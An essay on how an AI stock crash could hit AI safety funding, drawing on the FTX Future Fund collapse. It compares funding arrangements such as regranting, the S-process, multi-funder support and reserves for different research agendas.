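A crash could also damage AI safety's reputation. People who had warned for years that AI was advancing dangerously fast would look like alarmists, or as if they had believed the hype longer than anyone else. Politicians would have less reason to listen to them and graduate students less reason to join them. Projects would close for lack of money, the remaining staff would become discouraged, and public quarrels over what had gone wrong could drive away the donors who were left. AI's own reputation suffered in a similar way after the bust of the 1980s, when even people who still worked on AI avoided the term.

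AI safety has opponents who would be glad to make this argument. Olson describes sharp White House criticism of effective altruism, the movement to direct money to wherever it does the most good. Many AI safety donors have close ties to the movement. After a crash, many people would assume the warnings about AI had been wrong, so the critics would not need to prove it. But a fall in share prices is poor evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

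### Would the money matter less?

A crash that wipes out most of AI companies' value may be less worrying if its cause is slower progress, because researchers will have more time to solve the problems before dangerous systems arrive. One of Chen's respondents suggested that "funding is worth much less in that world". On this view, safety donors have a reason to own AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging, because they will be richest when AI is advancing fastest and the need is greatest.

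The argument depends on why the crash happens. Share prices can collapse because interest rates rise, or because competition destroys the companies' profits while their models keep improving. Chen raises the possibility that a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's model. In cases like these, safety researchers would lose funding without gaining any time. Mission hedging would fail, because donors would have less to give while the danger was as great as before.

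More time is also less useful to a field that has lost researchers. Suppose 200 researchers expected to have five years, and a crash halves their number but doubles the time available. The field can still do 1,000 researcher-years of work. But an agenda that had four of the 200 might keep only one or two, with nobody able to supervise students, and ten years would not be enough to revive it. The slowdown would most help agendas that stayed above their minimum viable scale, which would probably be the popular ones.

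A slowdown therefore weakens the case for spending as much as possible now, but it strengthens the case for keeping small agendas alive, because it would take longer to learn which of them mattered. This is also affordable, since a group of four theorists costs perhaps $1 million a year, and a funder with $26 billion left after a crash could support it indefinitely.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already lost one major donor suddenly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, only some of them for AI safety. It had also given budgets to more than 100 regrantors, who could choose different projects to support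 but all depended on Bankman-Fried's company for the money.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because they expected the money.

Organizations that had already received grants from FTX could lose the money too, because FTX's creditors could try to recover it. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, said it would return $1.25 million. In 2023, FTX's lawyers went to court to get records of $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, the parent organization of several effective altruist charities, later agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In an ordinary fall in share prices, grantees could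 keep what they had already received.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from researchers who had lost FTX funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pointed others to its fast-track grants. But neither could simply replace the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area while it decided how much more selective it would have to be. Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two thirds of its value that year, so Open Philanthropy, the main alternative funder, had less money when more researchers needed it.

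FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake was later sold for $884 million and that the proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers. Anthropic's value had risen while FTX failed, so a donor with money in AI could have helped researchers who had relied on cryptocurrency. In an AI crash, Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees could all lose money at once.

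Rising public interest in AI also helped the field after the bankruptcy. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, on November 30, 2022, and over the following months far more people began to take AI and its risks seriously. This helped safety researchers attract students and new donors. The field has never had to recover from a loss of money while the public was losing interest in AI.

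Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In AI safety, many still had little choice of funder in 2025, when Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the money. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient to remain overwhelmingly dominant as other donors arrive. Its share seems to be falling, but the largest new donors own stock in the same few companies.

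## Which arrangement suits which AI safety agendas

An AI safety agenda's chances of surviving a crash also depend on the smallest scale at which it can work and on who pays its researchers, both of which vary enormously. One interpretability project began with a request for $2,500, while in 2026 Coefficient gave a new theory organization $160 million.

### Researchers without a university salary

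A Discovery Grant, worth roughly US$34,000 a year, is designed for researchers with a university salary, which many AI safety researchers lack. If a theorist without a university post costs $250,000 a year including overhead, a year's grant would support them for about seven weeks. With $30 million a year, a funder could give grants of that size to nearly 900 professors or employ 120 full-time researchers.

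A funder could still build a Canadian-style base of professors who want to work on safety. Britain's Alignment Project spreads its money fairly widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the project's first 60 awards, which would average £450,000 if they used its whole £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the project, partly to support conceptual approaches outside the leading AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

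But some of the people best suited to unfashionable work have left universities. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small nonprofit, according to Resolution, an organization he helped found in 2026. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to AI safety. The move gave Murfet time and colleagues for this work, but his university would probably have kept paying him through a downturn.

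For researchers like Murfet, a funder could promise five years of salary and decide on renewal a year before the money ends. That would cost about $1.25 million per person, seven times as much as a five-year Discovery Grant. Broad base funding for AI safety will therefore support far fewer researchers than Canada's does, unless most of them have university posts.

### Theory done by a few people

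Broad base funding suits theoretical agendas well, provided the grants cover salaries, because these agendas can survive on very little money. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, according to *When you donate can matter more than where*, an essay from Manifund. Three or four people can keep this kind of work going and teach a successor. For about $15 million, a donor could support a group of four for fifteen years and hand over much of the money before any crash.

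Coefficient has also made a concentrated bet on theory, a $160M grant to Resolution. Led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, Resolution brings together Timaeus and researchers from the institute's alignment team. It wants principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves safely in training will also behave safely in the outside world. At launch it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, and would be the only funder at first. The grant is larger than everything the other main AI safety funders gave in 2025 combined.

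Resolution justifies its size by arguing that theories often fill one another's gaps. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but that helps only if training leads them to it, and learning theory might show whether it does. Researchers in separate organizations who exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to make such connections if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

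This is a good argument for making fast progress. To keep a variety of agendas alive, $160 million could instead support ten groups of four theorists for sixteen years, with different employers and renewal dates. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial freedom over topics and hiring, so its divisions may remain intellectually distinct. But if Coefficient declined to renew the grant and nobody replaced it, all the divisions would lose that funding at once.

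Resolution also does not plan to hire early-career people who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this may hurt their opportunities, and that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people who can found new groups. Some of its staff came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, so this concentrated bet has already drawn people away from a broader program. A funder that backs Resolution should also pay for smaller groups that train beginners, or there may be nobody to replace Resolution's senior researchers.

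### Interpretability on open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and study its internal workings. The company cannot take back downloaded copies, so a downturn would not end researchers' access. Interpretability researchers who use these open models therefore need less money and less permission than those who need the newest commercial systems.

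Some AI safety research can start with little money. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what a model's components respond to, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund. *Why self-fund your regranting* reports that it became infrastructure used by DeepMind and Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab reserves its credits for safety research on open models, such as testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, giving independent researchers a little of what a university department provides.

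Something like a Discovery Grant would work best here. Professors and students can do much of the research, and a base grant with some money for computing would help a lot. If a downturn halved the number of groups, the rest could continue with the same models.

Shared tools are the weak point of broad base funding. Dozens of groups may rely on a site like Neuronpedia, but none of their grants covers its maintenance. A funder should probably combine many small research grants with long-term funding for the people who run the tools, much as DARPA paid for a shared chip-making service.

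### Experiments that need frontier models

Some experiments require a lot of computing power or access to the strongest models. These experiments are expensive even for small teams, because they need engineers and good security as well as researchers. Redwood Research's $36 million grant is closer to the scale required than anything Manifund can offer. Splitting it into $50,000 grants would fund many smaller projects but none of these experiments.

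Money isn't enough, either, because some research also depends on access. Redwood could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI's cooperation. Resolution expects some leading models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods. AI companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who have not invested heavily in security, and in some cases the companies may not control who gets access.

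A concentrated bet therefore suits this work better. In a downturn, the funder should usually close some groups and keep the others fully funded, since a group that can no longer afford its security may also lose its access. The remaining groups should have experiments ready to run on open models. If AI progress had slowed, open models might catch up with the frontier and computing might become cheaper, so the work could continue on less money. If only share prices had fallen, groups limited to open models would still be unable to study the best ones.

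AI companies do a lot of this research themselves, so it doesn't depend entirely on independent groups. But according to Resolution, most safety research inside these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, almost all of them experimental. Independent groups are most worth protecting if they try something the companies neglect.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a move toward larger grants. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026, and it encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries. These help grantees compete with AI companies for staff but also raise the cost of keeping each person through a downturn, so some groups will find it harder to shrink than they would have a few years ago.

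### Fewer people or larger computing bills

AI systems now do much of the work that once required research assistants, such as writing code and running experiments. In 2026, one disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Two theorists with good AI tools can probably do what recently would have taken four or five people, so smaller teams can make progress.

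It lowers the minimum for survival less. If one of two researchers leaves, the other has to continue alone, and somebody still has to train a successor. Resolution considers it hard to judge which theorems are worth proving or which experiments are worth running, and doubts that current AI systems do this as well as the best human researchers. People learn that judgment over years, usually from a mentor, so an agenda that replaced all its junior staff with AI would have nobody learning it.

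At large organizations, automation seems to add computing costs without eliminating payroll. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from heavy use of AI, but it was still planning to hire dozens of people. It first sought $100 million to $150 million and was preparing to raise at least ten times as much if the approach worked. A small group that can't meet the companies' security requirements might also be unable to use the best models as assistants, which would put it further behind.

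One advantage of higher computing costs is that a group can stop buying computing time in a downturn and start again three years later, whereas a researcher it dismisses may never come back. So a funder should promise salaries for many years and award computing money for one or two years at a time. NSERC's old Accelerator Supplements similarly added temporary money to a stable base. The grant to Resolution resembles them on a much larger scale, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring success and computing needs.

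### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of $50,000 to $400,000, according to Richardson in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. Its regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its largest. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to regrantors most of the time. It generally does not let them pay their own salaries, and it more strictly examines grants to projects they advise.

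The Manifund essay on Timaeus estimates the value of such early support by treating each donation as if it had bought shares in the group. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and the essay credits it with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 in regrants would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on its whole regranting program.

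This calculation shows that regrantors found a group that a much larger funder later wanted, but not that the group's research was valuable. It measures success by one funder's enthusiasm, so an agenda that Coefficient never liked would count as worthless even if it turned out to be right. The essay's example is also the program's best result, and the figure of a fifth is a guess.

Regrantors are not always independent of one another. Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money partly because of his endorsement. When Apart Research, which trains new researchers, appealed for urgent support in 2025, four regrantors gave it $115,000. But $100,000 of that came from Richard Ngo, according to Manifund, so most of this support depended on one person.

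Manifund wants to expand, and *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that it is easier to find talented people and increase their budgets than to build up a foundation's staff. *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposes giving each regrantor $50,000 if Manifund can raise $2 million, which would be enough for 40 people. Forty independent judges would give strange ideas many chances to start, though most of those ideas would soon need a larger funder.

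### Combining evaluators' preferences

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, in which each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organization. That figure normally falls as the organization gets more money. Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns allocating money to whatever they value most at that point. The fund says the evaluators discuss the results and revise their estimates until the last meeting. The donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator.

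Suppose six evaluators have equal influence over $12 million, and only one of them likes a certain agenda. A majority vote would reject it. Under the S-process, that evaluator could direct up to $2 million to it. This is an advantage for minority research agendas, provided the donor chooses evaluators who disagree. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three separate tracks, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, but all of them were advising one donor, Jaan Tallinn, so the money still came from a single source.

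*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) adapts the method for several donors. Donors and evaluators each list what they would fund, in order, and donors can also list evaluators they trust. If several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $9 million, another has $3 million, and both would fund a laboratory up to a total of $200,000. The first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000. If the second would go up to $260,000, it pays the additional $60,000 alone.

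Lightcone Commons points out that charitable donors have a reason to wait, because if others pay for a popular project, they can save their money for things only they value. Splitting the bill solves this common problem. Once everyone pays a share of the popular projects, a donor has more left for an agenda nobody else likes, but still has to pay that agenda's full cost.

Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months. Lightcone Commons has now decided the first round's grants. Projects that can't wait for the next round can apply to "direct grantors", who have their own budgets. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the $10,000 goes back to the grantor, who can spend it again.

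Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and Lightcone Commons takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million would earn $20,000 for at least 60 hours' work in the first round. The pay is decent, but it rewards evaluators for winning donors' confidence, which may be harder for someone with unusual taste.

Lightcone Commons is better at starting projects than at guaranteeing their funding. Donors can leave at any time before they commit to a round's final grants. After that they have two months to pay, and the platform bans anyone who doesn't. They don't have to return for the next round, so total funding could fall very quickly in a crash. For an agenda that needs fifteen years, the platform would have to attract donors willing to make long grants, or another funder would have to take over.

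### Several funders and a reserve

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research nonprofit with five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI received the funding commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It says having several funders will help it withstand changes in the funding environment.

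How much having several funders helps depends on whether the group could live with less. Suppose each funder has an independent 70% chance of continuing through a downturn. A group with one funder then has a 70% chance of keeping its whole budget. If two funders each pay half, there is a 91% chance that at least one will stay, but only 49% that both will. Splitting the cost therefore makes a group safer if it can survive on half its budget, but more likely to fail if it can't. FAR.AI could presumably carry on with the 15 researchers it had before, so several funders probably make it safer. A group with high fixed costs might prefer one very reliable funder.

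FAR.AI's funders are also partly correlated. Besides Coefficient, they include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

Reserves can protect a group whose funders all cut back at once. If its income falls by half for three years, it needs one and a half years' budget in reserve to avoid cuts. That is $1.5 million for four theorists who cost $1 million a year, and $22.5 million for a laboratory that spends $15 million a year. Even if the downturn lasted fifteen years, the theorists would need only $7.5 million, which a rich donor could set aside now. Few donors would leave idle the $112.5 million that the laboratory would need while urgent work went unfunded.

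The reserve should be in cash or government bonds, not AI shares. A multi-year promise is less safe than money already in the bank, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered. Donors may reasonably hesitate to give fifteen years of funding up front, because the group could lose its direction or its best people. They could instead put the money in a separate trust that pays the group each year unless independent trustees find that the group has stopped doing serious research.

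### One dominant funder or two

New AI donors could give to Coefficient, which has experienced staff, or build a second funder of the same size. With a second funder, a group's survival would no longer depend on convincing one program officer. People in separate organizations are also more likely to notice each other's mistakes. A dominant funder can narrow a field without rejecting anything, because groups choose their plans based on what they guess it will like.

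Size can also be a problem. Coefficient may not be able to double its grants every year, so large new donations might sit unspent. One organization may also struggle to judge grants of $100,000 and $100 million equally well, although Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited applications in 2025 for everything from small computing credits to the launch of new organizations.

The most practical objection to a new funder is that there are too few grantmakers. It would probably recruit from Coefficient, which would weaken Coefficient. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, once wrote that difficulty hiring technical staff had limited its safety grants, though he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Two funders would also have to study many of the same applications, and might pay for the same thing twice. Sharing applications and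 splitting bills, as at Lightcone Commons, reduces that waste. Regranting eases the staff shortage because regrantors can keep their other jobs.

A more serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several funders can pay for a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder has an independent 5% chance of failing to see this. The chance that someone funds it is 5% with one funder, about 10% with two, 54% with fifteen and 87% with forty.

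The same arithmetic helps good ideas that most people reject, so a funder can't remove the danger without losing some of the benefit. Most misguided theory wastes only money and time, but some projects might help someone build a dangerous system or release a pathogen. Funders could agree to consult one another about harm and let a few of them block a grant on those grounds, while still deciding separately which safe projects look promising. Manifund's veto allows for this. Lightcone Commons gives donors and evaluators no way to block one another's grants, although it can itself refuse to handle a payment.

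Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that the field may be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. Austin Chen replied that AI safety needs a kind of court to settle allegations about people in the community. Such a body could help funders who don't know an applicant, but it would need to treat the accused fairly and not punish them for unpopular opinions.

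Having two large funders would be a modest risk compared with having forty regrantors, and on balance the second funder seems worth the extra cost. It would protect unfashionable agendas from one organization's blind spots even if both funders had the same kind of wealth, but it would protect them from a crash in AI shares only if its donors had already sold most of theirs.

### Which agendas should end

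Funders also have to decide what is worth protecting. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun wishes that most AI safety researchers were more ambitious and argues that jobs and funding discourage ambition. Ambitious projects are hard to evaluate because they rarely have good short-term milestones. The directions Braun admires, such as agent foundations and the theory of deep learning, have some funding, but the people who choose them could often earn far more at an AI company.

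Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how a model computes its answers, had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its ambitious atmosphere had made the research worse. He appreciated that people had tried agent foundations, but wasn't excited about encouraging more of it.

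A Coefficient grantmaker said that in the past year Coefficient had made around $40 million of grants to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. So a theorist who wants funding has a real chance of getting it, although the grantmaker did not think the figure settled how strongly incentives discourage ambition. Another participant guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals, and that many of them have strong opinions. Those opinions are a reason to want several funders, but the small number of evaluators suggests that forty new regrantors may not all be good judges.

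Interpretability researchers are having the same argument. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports disappointment with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its authors' own work, and urges a shift to problems where researchers can measure whether their methods help. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that interpretability will then have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. The work that scores well will survive, and it may not be the work that leads to understanding.

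If the people who know an agenda best are disappointed with it, that is good evidence against it, and better evidence than its unpopularity among outsiders. But it is not conclusive, since neural network researchers had many disappointing years before fast processors and large data sets arrived. A funder should ask whether something specific, such as cheaper computing or better AI assistants, might remove the obstacle, and whether anyone capable still wants to work on the agenda.

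Shlegeris's objection is mostly about how many talented people an agenda absorbs, so it applies much less to four people working on a mistaken idea than to two hundred. A funder who agrees with him about interpretability could therefore stop encouraging newcomers but still pay a few committed people to continue. Braun's view supports much the same policy for agent foundations, which is already small. The two would disagree about how much to expand an agenda, but paying a few people to keep one alive is cheap enough that they may not need to settle that.

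This tolerance has to depend on cost. A theory group that costs $1 million a year deserves the benefit of the doubt for a long time. An experimental program that costs $30 million a year should show regular progress, because the same money could pay for thirty theory groups. Even an inexpensive agenda should end if its work is dangerous, if its own researchers no longer believe in it, or if it has had money for years and still can't attract anyone to carry it on.

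For about $125,000, a funder could pay a researcher from an agenda that is ending to spend six months writing down the methods, the failed experiments and the reasons for stopping. Anyone who wanted to revive the agenda after a downturn would then have more to work from than the published papers.
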